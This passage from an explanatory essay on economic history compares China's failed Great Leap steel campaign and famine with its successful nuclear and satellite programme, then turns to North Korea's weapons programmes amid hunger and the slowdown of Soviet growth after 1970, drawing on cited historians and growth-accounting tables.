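This is good evidence that provincial officials knew about the famine in 1959. The inference about Beijing is weaker, because leaders who knew but put industry and exports first could have made the same decisions. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao depended on peasant support and did not want to lose it, and that he reversed most of the Leap's policies once he understood what had happened. They also point out that the government had sent help after the floods of 1954 and 1956. But acknowledging this famine, unlike those floods, meant admitting that Mao's Leap had failed.

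Other evidence suggests that leaders knew a good deal. A few reports of grain shortages reached Beijing in 1959. Leaders told the officials who had sent the reports to find their own solutions. Some months later, the same officials reported that the problem was under control, although it had grown worse. *Stalin's and Mao's Famines* describes Mao's temporary retreat in response to the crisis in 1959, which he would hardly have made if he had thought all was well.

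That summer, at a Party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap and the false harvest reports, but not mentioning famine. Mao had him purged. Frightened officials went on reporting high yields and hiding deaths. In September, a month after Zhou had given figures for the unsuitable iron, *Peking Review* still credited the mass movement with the steel industry's growth.

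The cut in sown area is strong evidence that leaders believed there was a grain surplus when they planned for 1959, but not of what they believed a year later. Grain exports are harder to excuse, because China exported a record 4.2 million tonnes in 1959 and another 2.7 million in 1960, when the famine was at its worst. At 200 kilograms per person, the two years' exports could have fed about 34 million people for a year. State granaries held a further 16.5 million tonnes in 1960.

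Leaders could also have obtained better figures by asking for them. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but to keep the true numbers in case Beijing wanted them later. Private grain markets were closed, so rising prices could not reveal the shortage, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. In the Xinyang district of Henan, where at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, officials stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of the disaster there in October 1960 and even had his bodyguards visit their home villages and report back.

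Mao and his colleagues probably knew by 1959 that there were serious shortages and that many reports were false, but did not grasp how many people were dying. They were responsible for much of their own ignorance, because they had punished the people who might have informed them.

### A simple target that needed millions of producers

Mao's backing gave the steel campaign all the priority it needed, but its target failed most of the conditions for being checkable. Tonnage didn't measure usable steel, and nobody independent of the producers could safely reject bad iron or report failure. The Soviet army had used its own inspectors to refuse defective shell cases, but the peasants' iron had no comparable buyer.

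The campaign also had a single target, but it was a broad undertaking. The Soviet atomic project had employed roughly 600,000 people. China's rural iron, steel and other heavy industries took in about 17 million former farm workers within a year, who worked at hundreds of thousands of sites with different ores, fuels and skills. China's own nuclear weapons programme, which continued through the same years, needed a tiny fraction of that labour.

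Taking so many people from farming eventually hurt industry too, because the country could not feed its steelworkers. *The Development of Mainland China's Steel Industry Since 1958* gives official steel output for 1960 as 18.45 million tonnes, more than three times the 1957 level. In 1961 the government began importing millions of tonnes of grain and sent millions of workers back to the villages, and industrial output fell.

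## China's nuclear weapons and first satellite

In the summer of 1961, the Chinese government was sending millions of workers back to the villages but adding people to the atomic industry. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) assigned students, scientists and labourers to the industry, along with factories, equipment, medicine and hospitals. China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first satellite in April 1970. The Chinese name for the whole programme is Two Bombs, One Satellite, and the "bombs" are the nuclear bomb and the ballistic missile.

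Liu explains in *Sources on China's Nuclear History* that the military archives are closed to civilian researchers, so historians rely mainly on official publications and memoirs. The people who wrote these sources had good reason to celebrate the programme and, after Mao's death, to blame its troubles on his radical allies.

### Soviet help and its end

Nuclear threats during the 1954–55 Taiwan crisis helped convince Mao that China needed its own nuclear weapons, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*. In October 1954 he asked Khrushchev for help. Khrushchev told him to concentrate on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor.

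Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, describe how this offer grew into six agreements. They argue that Khrushchev gave this help mainly in return for political support. In June 1957 he survived a challenge from rivals in the Soviet leadership, and Mao backed him. That October the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles.

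China was already moving its own people into the work. In April 1956 the Central Committee ordered about 10,200 graduates, officials and workers transferred, while admitting that other departments would suffer. Counts of the Soviet specialists who came to teach them vary. One gives 233 who helped design and build nuclear plants, while a former vice minister recalled more than 1,000 specialists. Moscow instructed each weapons specialist to lecture only on his own part of a 1951 bomb design.

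Sino-Soviet relations worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan without consulting Moscow. By one account, the promised bomb model then sat for about half a year in sealed railway cars while its guards waited for an order to send it. In June 1959 the Soviet leaders wrote that they were withholding the model to avoid endangering talks on a nuclear test ban. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of that letter. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had left, taking important blueprints with them.

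The Soviet Union had promised to help China build 30 nuclear industrial projects. Nine were complete by September 1960, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without its six agreements with the Soviet Union, which covered everything from uranium mining to the test itself. They seem right about the date, since the Soviet Union withdrew only after it had trained many of the people and started many of the plants. Chinese histories instead emphasise what China did alone after the withdrawal.

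### Whether to continue

In July 1959, Zhou Enlai told the nuclear ministry's leaders to start again, do the work themselves and plan on it taking eight years. He also had them cut some programmes to concentrate on the most urgent problems.

By 1961 leaders were arguing over whether a starving country could afford advanced weapons. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, the vice-premier in charge of defence science, wanted to continue. He argued that the programme would deter a nuclear attack and improve conventional weapons, according to Wang (2010) in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*. A conference at Beidaihe agreed to continue, and Mao approved. Erickson (2014), in *China's space development history*, quotes the foreign minister, Chen Yi, as saying in August 1962 that China should make such weapons "even with the last penny". The opponents' case is harder to reconstruct because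 the official histories are written from the winning side's point of view.

In November 1962 the leadership created the Central Special Committee, chaired by Zhou, to get the bomb built. The committee could make technical decisions as well as settle disputes over resources. In December 1963, for example, it gave a missile warhead priority over an air-dropped bomb.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| March 1962 | The DF-2, a medium-range missile, fails on its first flight |
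| June 1964 | A redesigned DF-2 succeeds |
| October 1964 | First atomic explosion |
| May 1965 | An aircraft drops an atomic bomb |
| October 1966 | A missile carries a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres |
| June 1967 | First hydrogen bomb |
| April 1970 | First satellite |

Soon after the first explosion, Zhou passed on a plan for an air-drop test in 1965 and a missile test in 1966, according to a book extract published by ThePrint. Both took place on schedule, but the missile test was extremely risky because the warhead flew over an area where 10,000 civilians lived.

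The satellite took longer because it had lower priority. Mao called for one in May 1958, and some planners wanted to launch a heavy one at once. In 1959 Deng Xiaoping, then a senior Party leader, judged this beyond China's capacity. The Academy of Sciences suspended the project and turned to small research rockets and ground equipment. Leaders revived the project in 1965, when China had missiles that engineers could develop into a launcher.

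### Shelter, supplies and honest failure

Nie headed the commission for defence science from 1958 to 1970 and reported directly to the top leadership. For the 1964 test, engineers had a telephone line from the test site to Zhou. In a letter of 11 October 1964, Zhou told Mao and seven other leaders that everything was ready and that the commanders at the site would choose the day and hour according to the weather. These direct links gave the programme quick decisions from the top, while the people who understood the work still made some decisions themselves.

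Supplies depended on both rank and personal connections. In 1960 the Academy of Sciences became one of the four agencies with first claim on materials. Wang credits this to Gu Yu, an Academy administrator married to one of Mao's secretaries. In 1958 the Academy had waited for a special satellite budget of 200 million yuan, which it received only after she used her contacts. The government set up supply organisations for the missile programme within the metal, chemical, textile and other industries. By 1965 these could meet more than 96 percent of the programme's material needs.

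During the famine, Nie and his colleagues obtained extra food for the missile academy from the navy and four military regions. The food was for scientific and technical staff only.

Many of those scientists had trained abroad. Wang Ganchang, a leading designer of the bomb, had earned his doctorate in Berlin, and Deng Jiaxian, who led the early technical preparations, had studied at Purdue University in Indiana. Qian Xuesen, the missile programme's chief architect, had been a professor at the California Institute of Technology until the United States detained and then deported him on suspicion of communism. About 2,000 scientists returned to China between 1949 and 1956, and the Academy had first choice of them, especially for nuclear work.

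The scientists' foreign education made them politically suspect. When Nie investigated in the early 1960s, he found local Party committees treating scientists as technicians and ordering them to do farm labour. In 1961 the Party issued his "Fourteen Points", under which officials were to trust scientists and guarantee them five days of research in a six-day week. The Great Leap had also inspired demands for unrealistically ambitious missiles, which Nie resisted.

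China's leaders took the failure of the DF-2 missile in March 1962 much better than they had taken reports of grain shortages. The missile had vibrated in flight, and its engine structure was too weak. Nie told the staff that failure was a necessary part of the work, and Qian flew in to direct the investigation. The leaders who read the report provided more money and better test facilities, which the Soviet Moon rocket's engineers never got in time. After the redesign, all eight test flights in 1964 and 1965 succeeded.

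A false report would have been of little use anyway, because other countries could detect a nuclear explosion. The satellite's planners made outside confirmation part of the target by requiring that people be able to see the satellite from the ground and hear its signals all over the world.

### Hunger, persecution and delay

Workers on the programme went hungry despite the special rations. The Nuclear Museum says the famine hampered work on the bomb. Food reserved for technical staff did not help the labourers who worked beside them, and Erickson reports malnutrition among workers at the nuclear bases even during the Cultural Revolution.

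Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 to remove rivals and revive revolutionary zeal. Radical students and workers seized control of institutions across the country, including the Academy. Of its 170 senior scientists in Beijing, 131 came under attack. Political repression killed 106 Academy scientists of all ranks, including Zhao Jiuzhang, the geophysicist who had led the original satellite project.

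Zhou and Nie moved the Academy's weapons institutes under the defence science commission to protect them, but the violence soon reached the military. In June 1968 attackers beat to death Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist trained in Birmingham who directed work on materials for spacecraft. Zhou ordered armed guards for several hundred scientists and engineers only after this killing. By then Nie could do less to protect them, because radicals were attacking him for the Fourteen Points. He confessed in a written self-criticism to Mao that he had done more to encourage scientists than to criticise them.

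The nuclear ministry split into rival factions, and workers at its bases built dangerously unreliable radiation monitors. Work on the satellite and its rocket nearly stopped between 1968 and 1970. Zhou had to summon the factions repeatedly and forbid them to interfere with a ground test. For the launch, the army posted several hundred thousand militiamen along the telephone lines.

According to an official history, China could have launched the satellite by the end of 1968 without this disruption. Its compilers had an interest in blaming the Cultural Revolution, and new rockets are often late even in countries without such upheaval. But the deaths and factional fights are described in enough detail to make a serious delay believable. Work on the hydrogen bomb was disrupted less, perhaps because its designers had finished much of it before the worst of the violence.

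### Why the bomb succeeded and the steel campaign failed

Mao backed both the weapons programme and the steel campaign, and their most ambitious phases began within a year of each other, but they had little else in common.

| | Steel campaign | Weapons and satellite |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 17 million former farm workers in rural heavy industry | Over 15,000 in missile factories (1961); 11,328 Academy scientists and engineers (1966) |
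| Expertise | Mostly peasants new to ironmaking | Trained specialists, with early Soviet instruction |
| Measure of success | Tonnes reported by the producers | Explosions and flights that outsiders could detect |
| Treatment of critics | Dismissal or purge | Some protection, much weaker after 1966 |

The workforce figures for the weapons programme leave out the nuclear plants, the builders and most suppliers, and more than 500 organisations worked on the satellite's rocket alone. Even if the true total was ten or twenty times larger, it would have been a small fraction of the number of people making iron and steel. The 1958 satellite budget was about 1 percent of the 20 billion yuan that experts think the steel campaign wasted, but spending is harder to compare because that budget paid for only the beginning of one project.

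TDHJ's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes the success to steady political support, good organisation and protection from Mao's intervention. Support from the top can't explain why the weapons programme succeeded and the steel campaign didn't, since the steel campaign had too much of it. Protection from Mao also only partly explains the success, because his approval kept the weapons programme going in 1961.

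Size probably mattered most because China could feed and staff a small project. Nie could collect extra food for a few thousand specialists by asking the navy and some generals, but nobody could have done this for 17 million people in a famine. China also had enough trained physicists and engineers for one bomb project, but far too few ironworkers for hundreds of thousands of furnaces.

The steel campaign provides some evidence that expertise mattered. Modern plants made much better iron than the peasants' furnaces, although both worked under the same leaders and towards the same target. The plants also had better equipment and ore, so skill doesn't explain the whole difference.

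In China, a clear test of success may have helped indirectly by giving leaders a reason to leave the experts alone, although it hadn't saved the Soviet Moon rocket. Wang thinks the demand for hard results often softened political interference in the weapons programme. Steel officials, by contrast, could satisfy their superiors with a production figure, at least for a while, so they had less need of people who could make good steel.

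The most useful comparison for judging the effect of political shelter is within the weapons programme, before and after 1966. The satellite project's staff, technology and measure of success stayed much the same, but work slowed badly when the shelter weakened. This is better evidence than the comparison with steel, where all these factors differed at once, though it relies heavily on the official histories.

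The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive. China's aviation industry comes closest to a third case. It also employed specialists and made products whose success or failure was easy to see, but it had weaker protectors, and Erickson describes the Cultural Revolution's effect on it as utter devastation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of protection either, because leaders had already ranked aircraft below missiles when they allocated money and engineers.

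## North Korea's weapons programs amid famine and scarcity

China's famine ended within a few years, but North Korea has been short of food since the early 1990s and has built a nuclear arsenal in that time. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026. About 10.7 million North Koreans, more than 40 percent of the population, are undernourished, according to UNRIC's *North Korea*, a United Nations summary. One family has ruled throughout: Kim Il Sung until 1994, his son Kim Jong Il until 2011, and Kim Jong Il's son Kim Jong Un since then.

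### Famine first, most of the tests later

*The Method in North Korea's Madness* (Eberstadt, 2018) cites a CIA study which found that South Korea didn't catch up with the North in output per person until 1975. But the North relied heavily on foreign support. Between 1985 and 1989 the Soviet Union transferred about 7 billion dollars to it, much of it as military equipment, and in 1988 the Soviet bloc accounted for two-thirds of its trade, mostly at subsidised prices. By 1992 this trade and aid had fallen by nearly 90 percent.

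Farming suffered because it depended on industry, which was also failing. The government wanted the country to grow all its own food despite having little good land, so farms used large amounts of fertiliser and other industrial inputs. Brown (2018) describes coal mines that flooded because their pumps had no electricity, while power stations had no coal to generate it. The Public Distribution System, which supplied food rations to the cities, virtually collapsed.

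Haggard and Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, estimate that the famine killed 600,000 to one million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. Some other estimates are several times higher, partly because they relied on refugees in China, most of whom came from the badly hit north-east. If 12 percent of people died in a province of 2 million, but only 3 percent in the rest of a country of 22 million, the true toll would be 840,000. Applying the province's rate to the whole country would give 2.64 million. Estimates based on censuses tend to be lower, but they rely on a secretive government's figures. All the estimates depend on which years they cover and how many people they assume would have died anyway.

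| Years | Economy and food | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–92 | Soviet support peaks, then collapses | A reactor at Yongbyon begins making plutonium |
| 1993–94 | Food production is already falling | A crisis with the United States ends in a freeze on plutonium production |
| 1995–98 | Floods and famine | First long-range missile launch (1998) |
| 1999–2005 | Large-scale foreign food aid | A secret uranium programme comes to light (2002); North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty (2003) |
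| 2006–11 | Growing Chinese support | Nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009 |
| 2012–17 | Partial recovery | Four more nuclear tests; first flights of intercontinental missiles |
| 2020–22 | Border closure and severe food shortages | A record number of missile launches (2022) |
| 2026 | Over 40 percent undernourished | About 60 warheads; more enrichment capacity |

Testing was slowest when the country was poorest. Eberstadt counts one long-range missile launch in the 1990s and only three in Kim Jong Il's 17 years in power, and thinks the main reason was lack of money. Diplomacy is another likely reason. Under the 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and from 1999 it suspended long-range missile tests for several years. Both explanations suggest that weapons programs had less priority in practice than the period's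 slogan of "military-first politics" implied.

### How the weapons sector gets its supplies

The slogan also hid large differences within the armed forces. Forney (2016), in *Military Influence on North Korea's Economic Development under "Military-first Politics"*, finds that the state funded nuclear and missile work but couldn't maintain its enormous army. It let military units support themselves, and a separate "military economy" grew up. Units ran farms, factories and building projects, and their trading companies sold minerals and seafood abroad for hard currency. Some units also trafficked in drugs and arms. Forney's very rough guess is that these businesses made up 25 to 50 percent of the economy.

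Many ordinary soldiers still did not get enough food, and some stole it from civilians. The protected sector was therefore much smaller than the army, as the theory of priorities predicts for a country with so little to spare.

The Stimson Center, an American research institute, reports that the defence sector has had first claim on money, talent and technology. Officials also allocate electricity by political importance, though some rich households have used bribes to divert power from military bases.

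North Korea also needed foreign technology. It bought Soviet Scuds from Egypt and copied them to make its early missiles. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied designs and equipment for enriching uranium.

Weapons have also earned North Korea hard currency. Haggard and Noland estimate that in the early 2000s a third of the country's foreign income came from aid, a third from ordinary exports and a third from other sources, the largest of which was missile sales. More recently, North Korea has sold ammunition and missiles to Russia for its war in Ukraine. Its hackers also steal cryptocurrency, and the FBI says they took about 1.5 billion dollars' worth from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Outsiders can't trace how much of this money goes to the weapons programmes.

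### Counting warheads from outside

North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors in 2009, so the agency now relies mainly on satellite images. *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described a further extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Builders started it after mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. Another enrichment plant operates at Kangson, near the capital, and Yongbyon's plutonium reactor is probably still running. *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that work has also begun on a large facility beside that reactor.

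Satellite images can show a new building but not how well the machines inside it work. In April 2026, Grossi expected a significant rise in enrichment capacity but told reporters it was hard to calculate without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

Analysts estimate how much plutonium and enriched uranium the plants have produced, then divide by the amount each warhead needs. A country with 2,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could make 80 warheads at 25 kilograms each, or 133 with a design that needs only 15. Analysts must also guess how much of the material the country has put into weapons. Kristensen and Korda think North Korea has enough for at least 90 warheads and has assembled about 60.

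*North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a think tank's much higher figure, also based on production rates and recent expansion. Whether the true number is closer to 60 or 150 depends largely on what happens inside plants that no inspector can enter. The Swedish institute SIPRI, which publishes Kristensen and Korda's work, raised its estimate from 50 to 60 in one year (*President Lee*, The Asia Business Daily, 2026), but such an estimate can rise because of new information as well as because of new warheads.

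North Korea's reconnaissance satellite program has been less successful. The country tried to launch several satellites in 2023 and 2024, but only one reached orbit. Kim Jong Un called another launch a priority in February 2026, and engineers have since tested engines and renovated the launch site, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 28, 2026* (2026).

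### Counting hungry people

Hunger is also hard to measure from outside. A person counts as undernourished if their usual diet provides too little energy for a normal, active life. Statisticians estimate the national food supply and how unevenly people share it, then calculate how many fall below that minimum. According to a UN report cited by The Korea Times (2025), 45.5 percent of North Koreans, or 11.8 million people, were undernourished in 2020–22. The latest figure is slightly lower, but the difference is too small to prove that hunger has declined.

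Surveys of children provide more direct evidence, showing that about 18 percent of North Korean children under five are stunted by long-term malnutrition. The Global Hunger Index (2026) combines undernourishment with stunting, wasting (low weight for height) and child deaths. It has too little data to score North Korea exactly this year and provisionally classes its hunger as "serious", between 20 and 34.9 points.

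The country's earlier scores were 43.8 in 2000 and 27.4 in 2018, so hunger fell considerably over a period that included all six nuclear tests. It might have fallen faster without the weapons, but it clearly didn't always rise as the weapons programs grew.

### What the missing grain would have cost

People usually explain North Korean hunger by saying that the regime put military spending ahead of civilian needs. Noland writes in *Political Economy of North Korea* that this preference is so extreme that the economy doesn't produce enough to keep the population alive. A rough test of this claim is whether the money spent on nuclear weapons and missiles could have paid for the missing food.

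In 2021 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated North Korea's food gap at 860,000 tonnes (Taipei Times, 2021). Assuming grain cost 350 dollars a tonne including transport, filling the gap would have cost about 300 million dollars. Brown gives three estimates of the size of North Korea's economy, from a few years earlier.

| Estimate of national output | Billions of dollars | Grain bill as a share |
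|---|---|---|
| North Korean government, 2016 | 16.8 | 1.8% |
| Bank of Korea (South Korea), 2016 | 32 | 0.9% |
| CIA, 2015 | 30–50 | 0.6–1.0% |

If nuclear weapons and missiles took more than 1 or 2 percent of national output, they cost more than the grain bill, but no reliable figure for their cost exists. In recent years the government has said that defence takes about 16 percent of the state budget, though this probably leaves out the military's own businesses.

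If the military instead takes a fifth of a 32 billion dollar economy, and nuclear weapons and missiles take 5 to 10 percent of military spending, the weapons would cost 320 to 640 million dollars a year, or one to two times the grain bill. These shares are guesses, and halving both would lower the range to 80 to 160 million dollars.

Even if the totals match, the weapons budget could not all be spent on foreign grain, because grain imports require hard currency and much of the budget pays for North Korean labour and materials. But the budget also leaves out the trade lost because of the weapons. By 2018, UN sanctions imposed over the nuclear programme covered nearly all of North Korea's exports. If they reduced export earnings by 300 million dollars a year, that loss alone equalled the grain bill.

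North Korea's conventional forces probably burdened the economy more than its nuclear programme did. In the late 1980s, the country had barely 20 million people and more than 1.2 million of them, about 6 percent, were in the army. Haggard and Noland suggest that nuclear weapons seemed a cheap alternative to matching South Korea's forces. Cancelling only the nuclear programme would have left the burden of the conventional forces in place, and might have led the regime to spend more on them.

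### Money was not the only obstacle to food

North Korea could have imported more food in the 1990s without cutting its weapons budget. Brown thinks the output of a few large zinc mines would probably have bought enough grain to prevent the famine. The government blamed the famine on floods and the loss of its trading partners, but Haggard and Noland show that food production was falling well before the floods of 1995. Officials had time to earn or save foreign currency for imports but were slow to do so.

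Food also had to reach the people who needed it. The government classed only about a quarter of the population as politically reliable, and this classification affected who got food. It also restricted travel and punished some of the ways people tried to find food. Haggard and Noland estimate that 30 percent or more of foreign aid went to the military, the political elite, other undeserving groups or the markets. Aid that reached the markets still fed people, but only those who could pay for it.

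The 2021 shortage is good evidence that trade restrictions matter. FAO's *GIEWS Country Brief Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2021) put the 2020 harvest close to average and import needs close to their five-year average. But the government had shut the borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and trade with China had nearly stopped, so the grain the country needed from abroad was much harder to bring in.

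Since then, the state has restricted private markets and made itself the only legal seller of rice and maize, according to a UN report covered by the Manila Bulletin. Asiapress' *North Korea's Economy Seen Through a Large-Scale Price Survey (4)* (2026) found that in May 2026 a month's wages bought just one or two kilograms of white rice in four northern locations. Many families have other income, so wages understate what they can buy, but families without it can go hungry even when rice is for sale. FAO's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026) reports good growing conditions this year, based partly on satellite data. A larger harvest should help, but it won't give families who rely on wages the money to buy food.

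North Korea's leaders could have paid for much more food by spending less on the military, as the guns-or-butter account holds. But that choice alone explains the famine poorly, because the government also blocked cheaper ways of feeding people, including trade and private farming.

### Arguments over the defence budget

Some North Korean economists have questioned in print the priority given to defence. The Stimson Center traced the debate in the country's main economic journal, *Kyongje Yongu*. Between 2001 and 2005, while Kim Jong Il was trying out economic reforms, some contributors argued that defence spending undermined growth. Others replied that it stimulated the rest of the economy. Calls for a more balanced policy returned in 2008, and in 2011 articles on economic management replaced those on the defence industry.

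The Stimson Center thinks nobody could have published such disagreement without support from within the leadership. This is plausible in a country that punishes people for listening to foreign radio, but the publication alone doesn't show who the supporters were or how much influence they had. In 2013 Kim Jong Un announced that the country would develop its economy and its nuclear weapons together. The economy recovered somewhat, and he tested three more bombs by the end of 2017.

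### How the regime survived

Eberstadt admits that in the 1990s he could hardly imagine the North Korean state lasting another twenty years. It survived the famine partly because hungry people had no way to organise. Haggard and Noland describe a country with 200,000 or more political prisoners and virtually no independent organisations.

The regime also needed to feed only some people reliably. Haggard and Noland estimate the core political and military elite at about 200,000 people. At 200 kilograms of grain each, they would need 40,000 tonnes a year, less than 5 percent of the 2021 food gap. The state had to supply its police and enough of its army too, but this was a much smaller job than feeding the whole country.

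From 1997 to 2005, foreign donors gave North Korea an average of more than a million tonnes of grain a year. Eberstadt argues that its weapons made other governments more willing to help, so military strength may have brought in food as well as using up resources. Brown suggests that foreign aid gave the state just enough to survive but not to restore the full command economy.

As rations failed, people turned to private markets, which officials partly tolerated. Brown estimated that by 2018 the state controlled perhaps half of all economic transactions. The Kims kept their weapons programmes and their hold on power but lost much of their control over how ordinary people got food.

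## Soviet growth and the slowdown after 1970

The Soviet economy, which had supported North Korea, grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1928 to 1970, apart from the 1940s, but by only 2 percent a year in 1980–85. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, finds that among countries about as poor in 1928, only Japan did better. After 1970 Soviet leaders kept building steelworks, mines and pipelines, but these added less and less to output.

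### More inputs or better use of them

Economists divide growth among its sources with a simple equation:

growth of output = *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

Capital means buildings, machines and other equipment, and *a* is its weight in production, often about a third. Extensive growth comes from adding workers, machines and materials, while intensive growth comes from getting more output from the same inputs, which appears in the equation as higher productivity.

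In the 1960s Soviet capital grew by 8 percent a year and labour by 1.7 percent. If *a*, the weight on capital, is one third, capital contributed about 2.7 percentage points to annual growth and labour about 1.1. Output grew by 5.2 percent a year, so productivity growth accounts for the remaining 1.4 points. The economist Gur Ofer, whose figures Allen reproduces, also counts farmland and gets nearly the same result.

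| Growth per year | Output | Labour | Capital | All inputs | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8% | 3.3% | 9.0% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 1950–60 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 1960–70 | 5.2% | 1.7% | 8.0% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 1970–75 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| 1975–80 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 6.8% | 3.0% | −0.4% |
| 1980–85 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 6.3% | 2.5% | −0.5% |

From the start, Soviet growth came mostly from added inputs (extensive growth), and after 1970 it came entirely from them. Between the 1960s and 1980–85, the growth rate fell by 3.2 percentage points. Slower growth in inputs accounts for 1.2 points of the fall, and slower productivity growth for 2. Productivity growth here is whatever growth the inputs don't explain, so it also reflects idle machines, bad harvests and any error in the weights given to the inputs.

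Soviet capital grew much faster than output, a pattern that eventually leaves a smaller share of output for households to consume. Suppose a country's capital is worth two years' output. To increase that capital by 8 percent a year, the country must invest 16 percent of its output, on top of replacing what wears out. When capital is worth three years' output, the same growth takes 24 percent. Soviet investment rose from 8 percent of output in 1928 to 22 percent in 1950 and 35 percent in 1989. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002) reports that growth in consumption per head slowed from about 4 percent a year before 1973 to 1.9 percent in 1973–82 and 0.6 percent in 1982–87.

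### How fast the economy really grew

Harrison sets the official growth rates beside those of the CIA and of Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who challenged the official statistics.

| Growth per year | Official | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| 1960–65 | 6.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 1965–70 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 1970–75 | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 1975–80 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
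| 1980–85 | 3.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1985–87 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

Soviet output in 1987 was nearly eleven times its 1950 level at the official growth rates, but about four times at either Khanin's or the CIA's. The three series aren't quite comparable, because only the CIA's includes services to consumers, but much of the extra growth in the official figures is hidden inflation from overpriced "new" products. Khanin and the CIA disagree mainly about timing. On Khanin's figures, the economy had almost stopped growing by the early 1980s.

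Some of the slowdown was inevitable. Harrison argues that the fast growth of the 1950s was largely recovery from the war, and that output didn't return to its prewar trend until the 1970s. Soviet leaders mistook the recovery rate for the normal one. But recovery can't explain why growth in output per head fell from 3.5 percent a year to 0.9 percent after 1973. Western Europe slowed too, though much less. Soviet output per head rose from 32 percent of the western European level in 1929 to 49 percent in 1973, then fell to 41 percent by 1989.

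### Why it worked at first

In 1928 the Soviet Union had few factories and many villagers with too little to do, so almost any new factory could find workers without reducing farm output much. Stalin exploited this ruthlessly. Gregory and Harrison infer from the archives that he wanted the largest possible surplus of output over consumption, and that he put investment first unless war threatened.

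In 1928 the Soviet Union had capital worth 136 billion roubles outside farming. Allen uses simulations to estimate which policies mattered. He starts with an economy in which investment follows the pattern of the 1920s and firms hire only workers who produce at least their wage. He then adds Soviet policies one at a time.

| Simulated policies | Capital in 1939, billions of roubles |
|---|---|
| 1920s investment pattern, profitable hiring only | 163 |
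| Also puts more steel and machinery back into heavy industry | 259 |
| Also gives firms output targets and easy credit | 318 |
| Also collectivises farming | 344 |
| Actual figure | 345 |

Economists call this easy credit a soft budget constraint. A factory that lost money still got funds to meet its target, so it hired people whom a profit-seeking firm would have turned away. While labour was plentiful, this put idle people to work. Collectivisation, which caused a famine, added only 8 percent to the capital stock. The close match with the actual figure doesn't confirm every step, since other assumptions could produce the same total.

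Living standards may have risen as well. Allen estimates that consumption per head rose by a quarter in the 1930s, with almost all of the growth in the towns, whereas Abram Bergson's older estimates show no increase.

### When machines run out of workers

Suppose a factory has 100 workers, and each lathe needs one operator. The first 100 lathes add to output, but the next 100 add nothing, because nobody is free to run them. Most production is more flexible than this, since a better lathe can do the work of two people.

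Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in capital per worker that goes with a 1 percent change in what an extra worker adds to output relative to what an extra machine adds. It is zero in the lathe example and 1 in the commonly used Cobb–Douglas production function, which underlies Ofer's productivity figures. In *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*, Weitzman (1970) estimated it at only about 0.4 for the Soviet Union.

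He used a CES function, so called because it has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on capital *K* and labour *L*, and an elasticity of 0.4, output is

*Y* = (½*K*^(−1.5) + ½*L*^(−1.5))^(−1/1.5).

The 1.5 comes from 1/0.4 − 1. The Cobb–Douglas version with equal weights is *Y* = √(*KL*). This table keeps labour fixed at 1 and doubles capital three times. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the Soviet economy.

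| Capital | Output, elasticity 0.4 | Gain | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 1.30 | 30% | 1.41 | 41% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 13% | 2.00 | 41% |
| 8 | 1.54 | 5% | 2.83 | 41% |

With the low elasticity, output cannot exceed 1.59, however much capital the country adds. On this account, Soviet technology could have kept improving at a steady rate while growth slowed, because each new machine had fewer workers to operate it.

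Allen put Weitzman's estimates and the historical investment rates from 1928 onward into a simple growth model that left out the war. The model reproduced both the rapid growth and the slowdown, and its estimate of output per head in 1989 was within 10 percent of the actual figure.

### A disputed number

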